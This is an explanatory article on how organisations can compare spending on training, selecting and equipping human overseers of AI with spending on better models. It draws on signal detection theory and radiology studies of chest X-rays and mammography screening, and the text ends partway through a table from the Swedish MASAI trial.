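# When training human overseers beats improving the AI system

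## How to compare spending on overseers with spending on the AI

Many organisations that use artificial intelligence (AI) for consequential work have a person check it. For example, a radiologist reviews head scans after software has marked possible bleeding, and a recruiter reads a program's ranking of applicants before anyone gets an interview. An overseer is someone who checks an AI system's outputs or actions and can correct or stop them. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) divide the job into monitoring the system and intervening when something looks wrong, and they judge it by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. The European Union's data protection supervisor (EDPS, 2025) similarly considers oversight effective if it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes.

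An organisation that wants fewer harmful errors to reach patients or applicants can spend money to reduce the AI's errors or to help the people who check the AI catch more of them.

### What an oversight budget can buy

Three of the four possible purchases are for the human overseers: training, selection and tooling. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) points to training courses that show people a system's mistakes in advance, so that they recognise similar ones on the job. Selection means choosing overseers by measured ability instead of training whoever is available. Tooling covers displays, warnings, second opinions and other aids that help an overseer find errors, such as a confidence score beside each output or a filter that sets aside cases that don't need human review.

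The fourth purchase is a better model. Routing is the decision about which cases go to the AI alone, to a person alone, or to a person who sees the AI's output. It costs little in itself but changes what all four purchases are worth.

An organisation needs three rates to compare spending on overseers with spending on the AI. The model error rate is the share of cases in which the AI's output is wrong or harmful before anyone checks it. The catch rate is the share of those errors that the overseer notices and corrects. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct outputs that the overseer wrongly rejects.

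The catch rate is the hard one to measure because errors that nobody noticed don't appear in the records. The usual remedy is to place known faults, called seeded errors, in an overseer's queue to measure the catch rate or train the overseer to improve it. Small samples give rough estimates. If an overseer finds 30 of 50 seeded errors, the measured catch rate is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 74%.

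Measuring any of the three rates also requires someone to know the right answer. Later tests usually settle whether a scan shows a bleed, but they may not settle whether a shortlist of job candidates is fair. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) describes a hypothetical vendor that supplies its own minimum selection rates for minority groups as the standard of fairness, and questions whether the employer's overseer would be bound by it. If the vendor and the overseer disagree about what counts as an error, they will also disagree about the catch rate.

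### Telling wrong from right, and being ready to reject

Overseers can catch a high share of errors because they are skilled at recognising them or simply because they are quick to suspect them. Signal detection theory, developed by psychologists to study judgements made on noisy evidence, separates these two explanations. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who check AI.

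The theory starts from the idea that each output leaves the overseer with some impression of wrongness. Wrong outputs leave a stronger impression on average, but the impressions vary, and some correct outputs look worse than some faulty ones. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the point on the scale at which the overseer starts rejecting. Both follow from the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve:

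d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

A negative c means a person who rejects readily, and a positive c one who needs a lot of persuading.

OECS, the online encyclopedia of cognitive science, gives an example of two people, Anna and Ben, who try to recognise faces. Suppose they check AI outputs instead. Anna catches 84% of errors and wrongly rejects 16% of correct outputs, while Ben catches 98% and wrongly rejects 50%. Both have a d′ of about 2, which means they are about equally good at telling errors from correct outputs. Ben would look like the better safeguard if we counted only catches, but he catches more because he rejects outputs on weaker evidence. In 100,000 cases with 2,000 errors, he would catch 280 more errors than Anna and reject 33,320 more correct outputs, or 119 for each extra catch.

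A course that only makes people more suspicious will raise both catches and false alarms. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports this effect in an online game meant to teach people to spot misinformation. Across four replications with 353 students, players believed false posts less after the game, as its promoters had reported. But they also believed true posts less, by nearly the same amount, and did not get better at telling the two apart.

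*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) tested a better course, a 30-minute lesson on the telltale flaws of AI-generated images, on 32 US government analysts. Accuracy rose by 9 percentage points from 72%, and d′ rose by 0.36 with no significant change in the criterion. Most of the gain came from analysts mistaking fewer real photographs for fakes, so an evaluator who counted only the fakes they caught would have missed most of the benefit. However, the sample was small, and the analysts were retested straight after the lesson, so the study doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

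Tools can also shift the criterion. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 people judged whether a set of words contained a given theme, and some of them received advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time. People who saw the AI's recommendations accepted a theme on weaker evidence than people working alone. Overall accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the groups, so the usual scores did not reveal the shift. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling whether a theme was present, but their criterion was no steadier.

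Where should the criterion be? That depends on how common errors are and on what each kind of mistake costs. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, who are developing a commercial test of AI skills, give the standard formula. The overseer should reject when the evidence is at least this many times likelier to come from a wrong output than from a right one:

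threshold = (share of outputs that are right ÷ share that are wrong) × (stakes on a right output ÷ stakes on a wrong one)

The stakes on a right output are the benefit of accepting it plus the harm of rejecting it. The stakes on a wrong output are the benefit of rejecting it plus the harm of accepting it. If 2% of outputs are wrong, right outputs outnumber wrong ones 49 to 1, so an overseer should demand very strong evidence before rejecting one if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. Often they are not. *The Effects of Presenting AI Uncertainty Information on Pharmacists’ Trust* points out that a false alarm in a pharmacy may be a minor disruption, while a miss can lead to a dispensing error. This is a reason to raise an alarm on weaker evidence.

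The same formula precisely defines automation bias and automation neglect. An overseer with automation bias gives the AI's output too much weight and accepts its errors, meaning their criterion is too lenient towards the AI for the stakes. An overseer with automation neglect applies too strict a criterion for the stakes, giving the output too little weight and failing to use correct advice.

### The residual-harm formula

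Residual harm is the harm from AI errors that get past the overseer. It is a matter of multiplication:

residual harm = cases × model error rate × (1 − catch rate) × harm per missed error

If an AI handles 100,000 cases with a 2% error rate, it produces 2,000 wrong outputs. Overseers who catch 60% of these correct 1,200 and miss 800. The comparison of alternatives below assumes that every missed error does the same harm.

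| Situation | Model error rate | Catch rate | Wrong outputs | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2% | 60% | 2,000 | 800 |
| Better model | 1% | 60% | 1,000 | 400 |
| Better overseers | 2% | 80% | 2,000 | 400 |
| Both | 1% | 80% | 1,000 | 200 |
| Better model, but the catch rate slips | 1% | 50% | 1,000 | 500 |

Halving the AI's error rate reduces residual harm as much as raising the overseers' catch rate from 60% to 80%, because the higher catch rate halves the miss rate, from 40% to 20%. The same holds for any proportional cut. Making the AI err a tenth less often is worth exactly as much as making the overseers miss a tenth fewer errors, whatever the starting point. The better investment therefore depends on what each cut costs. The quantity to compare is the marginal return, which is the reduction in residual harm from the next unit of spending.

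An organisation pays to train each overseer, and pays again to train replacements when overseers leave. Developers can spread the cost of a better model over every case it handles, which favours spending on the model when it handles many cases. But many organisations rent their AI from a vendor and cannot improve it, so they can only wait for the next version or switch to another system.

Each purchase also reduces the benefit of the other. A better model prevents 400 missed errors from the starting point, but only 200 once the overseers catch 80% of errors.

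Missed errors are only part of the bill. The full cost is

residual harm + (correct outputs × false-alarm rate × cost per false alarm) + (cases reviewed × cost per review)

The middle term can grow large if training only makes overseers more suspicious. Suppose the overseers who catch 60% of errors have a false-alarm rate of 5%, and so reject 4,900 correct outputs. If a course raises their catch rate to 80% only by making them more suspicious, signal detection theory implies that their false-alarm rate rises to about 14.5%. They would catch 400 more errors but raise some 9,300 more false alarms. To reach 80% without more false alarms, the course would have to raise d′ by about 0.6. The analysts' half-hour lesson raised it by 0.36 on a different task, so a gain of 0.6 is ambitious but might be achievable.

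How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after the overseer rejects an answer. If a rejection triggers a quick second look, 4,900 false alarms may be tolerable. If the overseer's wrong answer replaces the AI's right one and does as much harm as a missed error, checking does more harm than good in this example once the false-alarm rate exceeds 1.2%.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026), 48 physicians and final-year medical students classified heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. When the AI was right 90% of the time, the participants were right about 81% of the time, so the AI alone would have done better. Because there were only two possible answers, the participants must have overturned between 10% and 21% of the AI's correct outputs. As the researchers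 made the AI progressively worse, the participants did better than the AI but worse than people judging the same sounds unaided. Schlicker and colleagues therefore define success as either beating the AI alone or doing no worse than an unassisted human. A budget for overseers should specify which of these it is meant to achieve.

Because of the last term, the cost of review, routing is worth revisiting whenever the model improves. Overseers who catch 60% of errors make one catch in every 83 reviews when the error rate is 2%, but only one in every 167 when it is 1%, at the same wage.

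### Why the two factors move together

The arithmetic so far holds the catch rate fixed when the model improves, but a better model might change the catch rate in at least three ways.

One is that people tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, a pattern called the prevalence effect and familiar from baggage screening. If halving the error rate lowers the catch rate from 60% to 50%, 500 errors get through instead of 400, and a quarter of the expected gain from the better model is lost. Part of this drop in the catch rate may be rational. Suppose Anna's criterion was ideal for a 2% error rate. At 1%, she should demand about twice as much evidence under the threshold formula. If she does, her catch rate drops from 84% to about 74%, and her false-alarm rate drops from 16% to 9%. Some of the better model's benefit then comes as fewer false alarms, so counting only missed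 errors understates it.

Overseers may also put in less effort when they have found nothing wrong for weeks. Sterz and colleagues note that shifting attention away from a reliable system is rational in the short run, but can harden into what psychologists call learned carelessness if nothing bad happens. An overseer who has stopped looking closely collects less evidence, so sensitivity falls without the drop in false alarms that a change of criterion could bring. Seeing the AI's answer first can have a similar effect, because people then notice the evidence that fits it.

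Overseers catch fewer of an AI system's errors when they tend to make the same ones. In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical diagnostic system that is right for 90% of patients, checked by doctors who are right for 80%. With 1,000 patients and two possible diagnoses, doctors whose mistakes are unrelated to the system's will disagree with it 260 times and be right in 80 of those cases. Even in this favourable case, they need some way of telling which 80. If the same difficult patients mislead both the doctors and the system, the doctors can catch fewer of its 100 errors. A better model may make this worse if it removes the easy errors and leaves those that people also make, or it may help if the remaining errors are ones anyone would spot. Only a test on the new model's actual errors can show which has happened, so a catch rate measured on the old model is weak evidence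 about the new one.

### Overseers who cannot act

All of this takes for granted that the overseer is in a position to do the job. Sterz and colleagues list four conditions for effective oversight:

- Causal power: the overseer can change what the system does or what follows from it. A stop button that doesn't work fails this test, and so does a workplace that routinely ignores objections.
- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to see the risk and to know which action would reduce it.
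- Self-control: the overseer can decide on an action and carry it through, which exhaustion or a hopelessly dull job may prevent.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A recruiter whose targets depend on filling posts quickly may not want to reopen a shortlist.

The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them, according to *Challenges of Human Oversight* by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues.

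An overseer without time, information or authority has a catch rate near zero, however skilled. Smaller obstacles can also lower the catch rate. If every override requires a written justification, some overseers will let doubtful outputs pass, and productivity targets that reward quick acceptance also encourage this.

Lack of time is the easiest of these to quantify. Suppose an overseer would recognise 80% of the errors in cases they examine properly, but has time to examine only a quarter of the cases and accepts the rest unread. The overseer then catches 20% of all errors. Perfect training would raise that to 25%, while enough time to examine half the cases would raise it to 40% without any training.

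## Chest X-rays: 227 radiologists and an AI better than most of them

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays, some of them with an AI's predictions. The researchers measured how much the predictions helped and estimated how much they would have helped someone who used them perfectly. The difference is an upper limit on what a hospital could gain by training its radiologists to use this AI better.

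The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier that Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays from 65,240 patients. It uses only the X-ray image to estimate the probability that the patient has each of several conditions.

### How the experiment worked

Most of the radiologists worked for teleradiology companies, which read scans remotely for American hospitals. Another 33 were on staff at VinMec, a Vietnamese hospital group. The radiologists read X-rays of 324 past Stanford patients, marked on a slider how likely each condition was, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. They were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same images.

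The researchers showed radiologists X-rays alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history consisted of the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, which can help interpret an ambiguous image. For example, a cloudy patch on the lung could be fluid, pus or blood. A persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely, while the absence of a cough makes cancer more likely.

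The radiologists followed one of three reading sequences:

- 159 of them read 60 patients each, 15 in each condition, and never saw a patient twice. This compares averages cleanly, but it can't show how one person's opinion of one X-ray changes when the AI's prediction appears.
- The 33 at VinMec read the same 60 patients four times, once in each condition, with at least two weeks between sessions so that they would forget. The gap seems to have worked. Their answers moved towards the AI's prediction when it was on the screen, but not when they had seen it only in an earlier session.
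- The other 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then read them again with it. Nobody had to forget anything, but a second look may help by itself.

Chest X-ray readings can seldom be checked against a known right answer, because many of the conditions have no definitive test and doctors order the tests that do exist mainly for patients they already suspect have the condition. Agarwal and colleagues therefore asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, to read all 324 cases with the clinical history. The researchers averaged the five specialists' probabilities for each condition and counted it as present if the average was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this experiment means agreement with that panel.

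The main measure is deviation, the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict of 0 or 1. A radiologist who gives 30% to a condition that the panel ruled out deviates by 0.30. The average was about 0.22. Deviation is different from a catch rate, which the researchers did not report. It depends on confidence as well as correct decisions, so moving from 30% to 10% for a healthy patient counts as an improvement even if the patient would have gone home either way.

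The main results cover two broad conditions, airspace opacity (the cloudy patch just described) and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest. On average, the panel found each in about 15% of patients.

### A better AI that did not make better readers

The researchers compared the AI with the radiologists using the area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that a radiologist or the AI gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient who has the condition than to a randomly chosen patient who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

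The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined the AI's prediction with the radiologist's probability scored 0.88, better than 86% of the radiologists. Since adding the radiologists' opinions improved the score, they evidently knew something the AI's output did not contain.

The AI's lead depends on whose opinion is used as the standard. When the researchers replaced the five specialists with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. A safer claim is that the AI agreed with a panel of senior specialists more closely than most of the radiologists did.

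Seeing the AI's predictions moved the radiologists' probabilities closer to the AI's, shrinking the gap by 18%. But their average deviation from the panel rose by 0.003, which is indistinguishable from zero. Under other versions of the standard, the effect ranged from an improvement of 0.006 to a worsening of 0.019. Clinical history cut deviation by 4%, or about 0.009. Readings took about 4% longer with the AI.

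Lack of effort is an unlikely explanation. The researchers offered some participants a chance to win $120 for accurate answers, but this did not significantly change their accuracy or the effect of the AI.

The average was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a condition a probability below 20%, and worse when it gave one between roughly 20% and 60%. The AI helped radiologists who had been unsure on their own but hurt those who had confidently ruled the condition out, much as wrong AI prompts have misled readers of mammograms. About 48% of the radiologists improved with the AI.

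Extra information should never hurt someone who uses it correctly, because they can always ignore it. Given these losses, the radiologists must have been making some mistake in combining the AI's opinion with their own.

### Two mistakes in combining opinions

Agarwal and colleagues describe the combining in terms of odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. New evidence multiplies the odds by a likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence is if the patient has the condition than if not. On a logarithmic scale the multiplication becomes addition, and the model is

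log-odds with the AI = d × (own log-odds) + b × (log of the AI's likelihood ratio)

The weight d is how much the radiologist's own reading counts, and b is how much the AI's prediction counts. For an ideal reader, both equal 1. When calculating the likelihood ratio, the ideal reader also counts only what the AI's prediction adds to what they have already seen.

The radiologists departed from this ideal on both counts. The estimated weights were b = 0.26 for the AI and d = 0.88 for their own reading. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect, because b is smaller than d. The model also fitted best when it assumed that radiologists treat the AI's prediction as independent of their own. The two aren't independent, because both come from the same image. If a shadow on the X-ray looks like pneumonia, it tends to raise both estimates, so a radiologist who counts both in full counts the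 shadow twice. The researchers call this signal dependence neglect.

A made-up case shows how this affects a reading. Suppose 15% of patients have the condition. A radiologist sees a hazy patch and, without the AI, would put the chance that the patient has it at 40%. The AI's prediction is 30%.

Taken alone, the AI's prediction of 30% is evidence for the condition because it is twice the usual rate. It raises the odds from 0.18 to 0.43, a likelihood ratio of 2.43. But the radiologist has already seen the patch. Suppose the AI usually gives a much higher figure when a patch like this is real disease, so that among patients with such a patch, a prediction of 30% is half as likely in those who have the condition as in those who don't. Given the patch, the prediction is then evidence against disease, with a likelihood ratio of 0.5.

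| Step | Ideal reader | Typical reader |
|---|---|---|
| Own log-odds (40%) | −0.41 | −0.41 |
| After weighting by d | −0.41 (d = 1) | −0.36 (d = 0.88) |
| Log of the AI's likelihood ratio | −0.69 | +0.89 |
| After weighting by b | −0.69 (b = 1) | +0.23 (b = 0.26) |
| Total | −1.10 | −0.13 |
| Final probability | 25% | 47% |

The ideal reader lowers their probability from 40% to 25%, while the typical reader raises it to 47%. In the experiment, radiologists likewise raised their probabilities on average when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, although ideal readers would have lowered them.

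Underweighting the AI can't explain the losses by itself. Radiologists who allow for the overlap and weight their own reading properly, but give the AI too little weight, move in the right direction and stop short, so any decision they change improves. If they ignore the overlap, they can move the wrong way, and giving the AI little weight then limits the damage. If the typical reader in the example learned to give both opinions full weight but still ignored the overlap, they would end at 62%, further from the ideal than before. A course that only taught radiologists to trust the AI more could therefore make readings like this one worse.

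The evidence for the overlap mistake is also firmer. When the researchers corrected the radiologists' own probabilities for overconfidence and underconfidence before estimating the weights, they got 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading. The correction removed most of the difference between the weights, but the model that ignores the overlap still fitted best by a wide margin.

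### The most that training could buy

Agarwal and colleagues sorted the readings into three groups, according to whether ignoring the overlap leaves the AI's evidence pointing the right way and no stronger than it should be, pointing the right way but too strong, or pointing the wrong way. For each group, they give the change in deviation they observed when radiologists saw the AI's predictions, and the change their model implies for other kinds of reader. Negative numbers are improvements. The bottom row is the average across groups, weighted by their share of readings.

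| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Observed | Ideal reader | Allows for overlap, underweights AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too strong | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.143 |
| Right direction, too strong | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 | −0.008 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 | −0.060 |
| Weighted average | 100% | +0.002 | −0.077 | −0.054 |

Perfect use of the AI would cut deviation by about 0.077 from a baseline near 0.22, or roughly a third, but the radiologists achieved almost none of that reduction. Correcting the overlap mistake alone would achieve about 70% of it, although the readers in the column that gives this figure also give the AI a weight of 0.53, about twice what the typical reader gives it.

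The potential gain from training is large compared with the other improvement in the experiment. Providing clinical history, a form of tooling, cut deviation by 0.009. A course that achieved a quarter of the ceiling would cut it by twice as much.

But 0.077 is an upper limit calculated from a table, and the researchers did not test a training course. The ideal reader is a machine-learning model that took a radiologist's probabilities and the AI's predictions for every condition, and learned from the panel's verdicts which combinations indicated disease. No radiologist could do this by eye. The researchers also note that their way of fitting the model may slightly overstate its performance.

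If software can combine a radiologist's probability with the AI's better than the radiologist can, a hospital might not need to train radiologists to do it. It could ask for the radiologist's probability first and let the software combine the two. Agarwal and colleagues mention such a system but leave it for later work, because radiologists who know that a formula will adjust their answers might start to skew them.

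Before the experiment, every participant read about how the AI worked and how accurate it was, watched a video, looked at fifty example X-rays with the AI's predictions, and had to pass a comprehension test. About 60% had used AI tools in radiology before. The participants still made both mistakes, so a brief introduction of this kind isn't enough to prevent them. The experiment can't show whether the introduction helped, because everyone received it.

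Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists across more than 100,000 scans as their hospital system introduced an AI that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. At first the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged, and by the second year they rejected 12%. This drop doesn't show that longer practice made them more accurate, because they could have either learned when the AI is right or stopped checking it closely.

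Some of the disagreements may have been mistakes by the radiologist. In Goldsmith-Pinkham, after a radiologist had diagnosed a clot that the AI had not flagged, the AI and the radiologist agreed on 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days that there was no clot. Treatment may have cleared some of those clots in the meantime, so the 54% isn't an error rate.

### Keeping the AI and the radiologist apart

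A hospital that can't correct these mistakes can route around them. Agarwal and colleagues asked who should decide each case, given the AI's prediction: the AI alone, the radiologist alone, or the radiologist with the prediction on the screen. For each option they added up

cost of a case = (dollar cost of a missed diagnosis × expected loss) + cost of the radiologist's time

The expected loss counts a missed diagnosis as 1 and an unnecessary one as about 0.5, the trade-off implied by the median radiologist's decisions. The researchers assume a radiologist's reading costs $10, close to what they had paid, and the AI's costs nothing. Showing the radiologist the AI's prediction doesn't lower that cost, because it saves no time.

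For airspace opacity, it was best to use either the AI alone or the radiologist alone, and rarely both together. When the AI's prediction was close to zero, the AI alone did better than radiologists who could see the prediction. When the prediction was in the middle of the scale, radiologists did better than the AI, and they did best when they couldn't see its prediction.

How many cases should go to a radiologist depends on what a missed diagnosis costs. If it costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost everything, since a $10 reading would have to prevent the equivalent of at least one miss in ten cases to pay for itself. If a miss costs $10,000, the reading only has to prevent one in a thousand. At the highest costs, radiologists take part in 51% of cases, mostly without the AI. This arrangement is more accurate than having radiologists read every case unaided, and it saves about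 $4.90 per case.

Ideal readers would change the routing. The share of cases sent to a radiologist with the AI's prediction would rise sharply once a missed diagnosis cost more than $100, and at $10,000 the AI alone would handle only 21% of cases. Training and routing are therefore partly substitutes. With radiologists as they are, a hospital does best to hide the AI's prediction in most of the cases it sends them, which costs very little. The value of a training course is what it adds beyond that. The 0.077 ceiling overstates this gain because it compares ideal readers with radiologists who see no AI predictions.

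Pranav Rajpurkar, one of the experiment's authors, has since argued for this separation. In an editorial in *Radiology*, a journal of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025), he and the physician Eric Topol called for AI systems and radiologists to have clearly separate roles. Rajpurkar described the current situation as being "stuck between distrust and dependence".

The plan has practical obstacles. It handles one condition at a time, while a real X-ray may show several. Most AI tools approved in the United States support a doctor's decision rather than make it, so a hospital may not be free to let the AI decide alone. Radiologists who receive only the cases the AI could not settle will learn to expect hard ones and may read them differently. Agarwal and Moehring examined this problem in a later experiment on fact-checking.

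CheXpert is also an older AI, from 2019, and works on images reduced to 320 by 320 pixels. A newer system might be more accurate, and one that could also read the clinical history would supply part of what the radiologists added. More cases would then go to the AI alone. Because the experiment used only one AI, it doesn't measure how much a better model would improve results, and its estimate of what training could add applies only to CheXpert.

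### Choosing better readers

The radiologists in the experiment varied widely in accuracy, so selecting the more accurate ones might improve oversight. The best evidence on how much skill matters in reading chest X-rays comes from a study without AI, *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2021). It used records of 5.5 million chest X-rays from the emergency departments of the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans. Who read each X-ray depended largely on who was on duty, so differences in results mostly reflect the radiologists rather than their patients.

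Radiologists differed in how often they diagnosed pneumonia. Moving a patient from a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates to one at the 90th would raise the chance of a diagnosis from 8.9% to 12.3%. Chan and colleagues found that the radiologists who diagnosed more pneumonia also missed more of it, counting a miss when a patient went home without a diagnosis and came back with pneumonia within ten days. Those radiologists must have been worse at telling who was ill. The usual explanation for differences in diagnosis rates is that some doctors are more cautious than others, or in terms of signal detection theory, that they have the same sensitivity and different criteria. But if radiologists differed only in caution, those who diagnosed more would have missed less.

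Chan and colleagues then built a model to separate skill from caution. Eliminating differences in skill would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 39% and in misses by 78%. Eliminating differences in caution would reduce the variation in diagnosis rates by 29% and have no significant effect on the variation in misses.

A uniform guideline can backfire. The average radiologist in the model treats a missed pneumonia as 6.7 times as bad as an unnecessary diagnosis. Less skilled radiologists know less about each patient, so they sensibly guard against misses by diagnosing on weaker evidence. If a hospital forces everyone to use the same threshold, these radiologists make fewer unnecessary diagnoses but miss more pneumonia, which is worse. In the simulations, the best single threshold left patients worse off than no rule. Setting a different threshold for each level of skill helped only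 a little.

Raising skill reduced both kinds of error and did much better than either rule. Chan and colleagues simulated bringing the weakest radiologists up to a minimum standard, such as the 25th percentile, which a hospital might attempt through training or selection. They also simulated pairs of radiologists pooling what they saw, which closed 35% of the gap between current results and perfect diagnosis. That figure is an upper limit because the simulation assumed that the two radiologists' errors were unrelated. Like Agarwal and colleagues, Chan and colleagues did not test a training course, and they did not estimate the cost of raising skill.

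Credentials are a poor guide to a radiologist's skill, so an employer who wants skilled readers would do better to measure their results. More skilled radiologists tended to be older, to specialise more in chest X-rays, and to write shorter reports but spend longer on them. The rank of their medical school made little difference, and large differences in skill remained among radiologists with similar backgrounds.

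Harvard Medical School's *Does AI Help or Hurt Human Radiologists' Performance?* describes a follow-up analysis of the experiment, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, which found that the AI helped some radiologists and hurt others. Agarwal and colleagues report that neither experience nor accuracy without the AI reliably predicted which radiologists it would help. A hospital would therefore have little reason to expect better results from giving the AI only to its senior staff or only to its weakest readers.

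Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, used data from all 227 radiologists and found that how well they knew their own accuracy was a better predictor of how much they gained from the AI. Someone who is 95% confident on average and right 90% of the time has a gap of 5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy. Among radiologists who were equally accurate without the AI, those with smaller gaps gained more from it.

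Martin scored each answer as right or wrong, across 15 conditions. On this measure, the AI raised average accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists whose gap was one standard deviation smaller than average gained about half a percentage point more than average, making their improvement roughly double. This makes sense if using advice well depends on knowing when you are likely to need it.

However, the pattern appears only when accuracy is held fixed. The confidence gap alone predicted nothing, so an employer would have to measure both the gap and accuracy. Less accurate radiologists also gained more from the AI once Martin took the gap into account, but a larger gain doesn't mean they ended up more accurate than their colleagues. The result for the confidence gap narrowly lost statistical significance when Martin gave every radiologist equal weight, and it was weaker under another common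 measure of how well people judge probabilities. Because Martin compared radiologists who already differed, the finding doesn't show that teaching people to judge their own accuracy would help them use an AI.

A more direct way to select overseers is to give them wrong advice and see who accepts it. In *Do as AI say* (2021), a study of how doctors respond to diagnostic advice, 28% of radiologists rejected all the wrong advice they received, and another 28% never recognised any of it. Among doctors in internal and emergency medicine, 17% rejected all of it and 42% never recognised any. Differences this large suggest that an employer could learn a lot from a short test with planted errors. The test would also have to include correct advice, to measure how often people wrongly reject it.

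## Breast screening: better AI, better workflow or better readers

In European breast screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast, and recall the woman for more tests if they suspect cancer. They find cancer in about five to seven of every 1,000 women screened. Some of the other women develop an interval cancer, one that doctors diagnose after a clear mammogram and before the next is due. The number of interval cancers is the best available measure of what screening missed, although some grow so fast that no reader could have seen them on the earlier mammogram.

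Researchers have measured, in separate studies, how much breast screening programmes gain from better AI, from dividing work differently between AI and radiologists, and from training the radiologists. The studies used different measures, so comparing the three gains takes some arithmetic.

### What wrong advice does to readers

Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for suspicion of cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI but which the researchers had simulated. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

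| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group misjudged more than half of the cases where the advice was wrong. The table compares wrong advice with right advice rather than with no advice, so part of each drop comes from losing correct help. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, cautions against applying the figures directly to practice because the study didn't use a real AI. The advice was also wrong in 30% of the last 40 cases.

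In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of ten readers from the British screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms unaided and again six weeks later with marks from a commercial AI. The researchers chose cases that the AI often got wrong. It had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something on 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

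For the cancers that the AI missed, readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, or by four or five cancers out of 14. (Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, so it is a hit rate, not d′.) The readers evidently had the skill to spot many of these cancers but overlooked them when the AI didn't mark them. They also searched a little less, fixing their eyes on 0.44 points per second instead of 0.47.

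False marks did no such harm. With the AI, readers correctly cleared 39% of the healthy women whose mammograms it had marked, up from 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one of these mammograms, with three marks that the AI scored at no more than 35 out of 100 for suspicion. Six of the ten readers saw something suspicious there without the AI, but only two did with it, perhaps because the low scores reassured readers.

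The round with the AI always came second, and readers recalled fewer women in both kinds of case. Some of the fall from 71% to 39% could therefore be because readers were generally more reluctant to recall women in the second round. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience with AI and that the study covered only one vendor's software.

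How much this effect matters depends on how often the AI misses a cancer. If it misses 10 cancers in every 100, and readers find 32 percentage points fewer of those 10, they miss about three more cancers. The AI is still worth using if its marks help readers find four more among the other 90. In another eye-tracking study, 12 radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and RSNA reports that they were more accurate with AI than without. They found 87.2% of the cancers with AI and 81.7% without it, according to Diagnostic Imaging (2025), although that difference was not statistically significant.

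### Sweden: one reader for most women, two for the riskiest

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI as part of a new workflow. It randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of women at each score. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start but were told to read the images before turning on the AI's marks. They were also told to recall the women in the top 1% of risk unless the AI was obviously wrong.

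*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a two-year follow-up of the women. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number of interval cancers.

| | AI-supported | Standard |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
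| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
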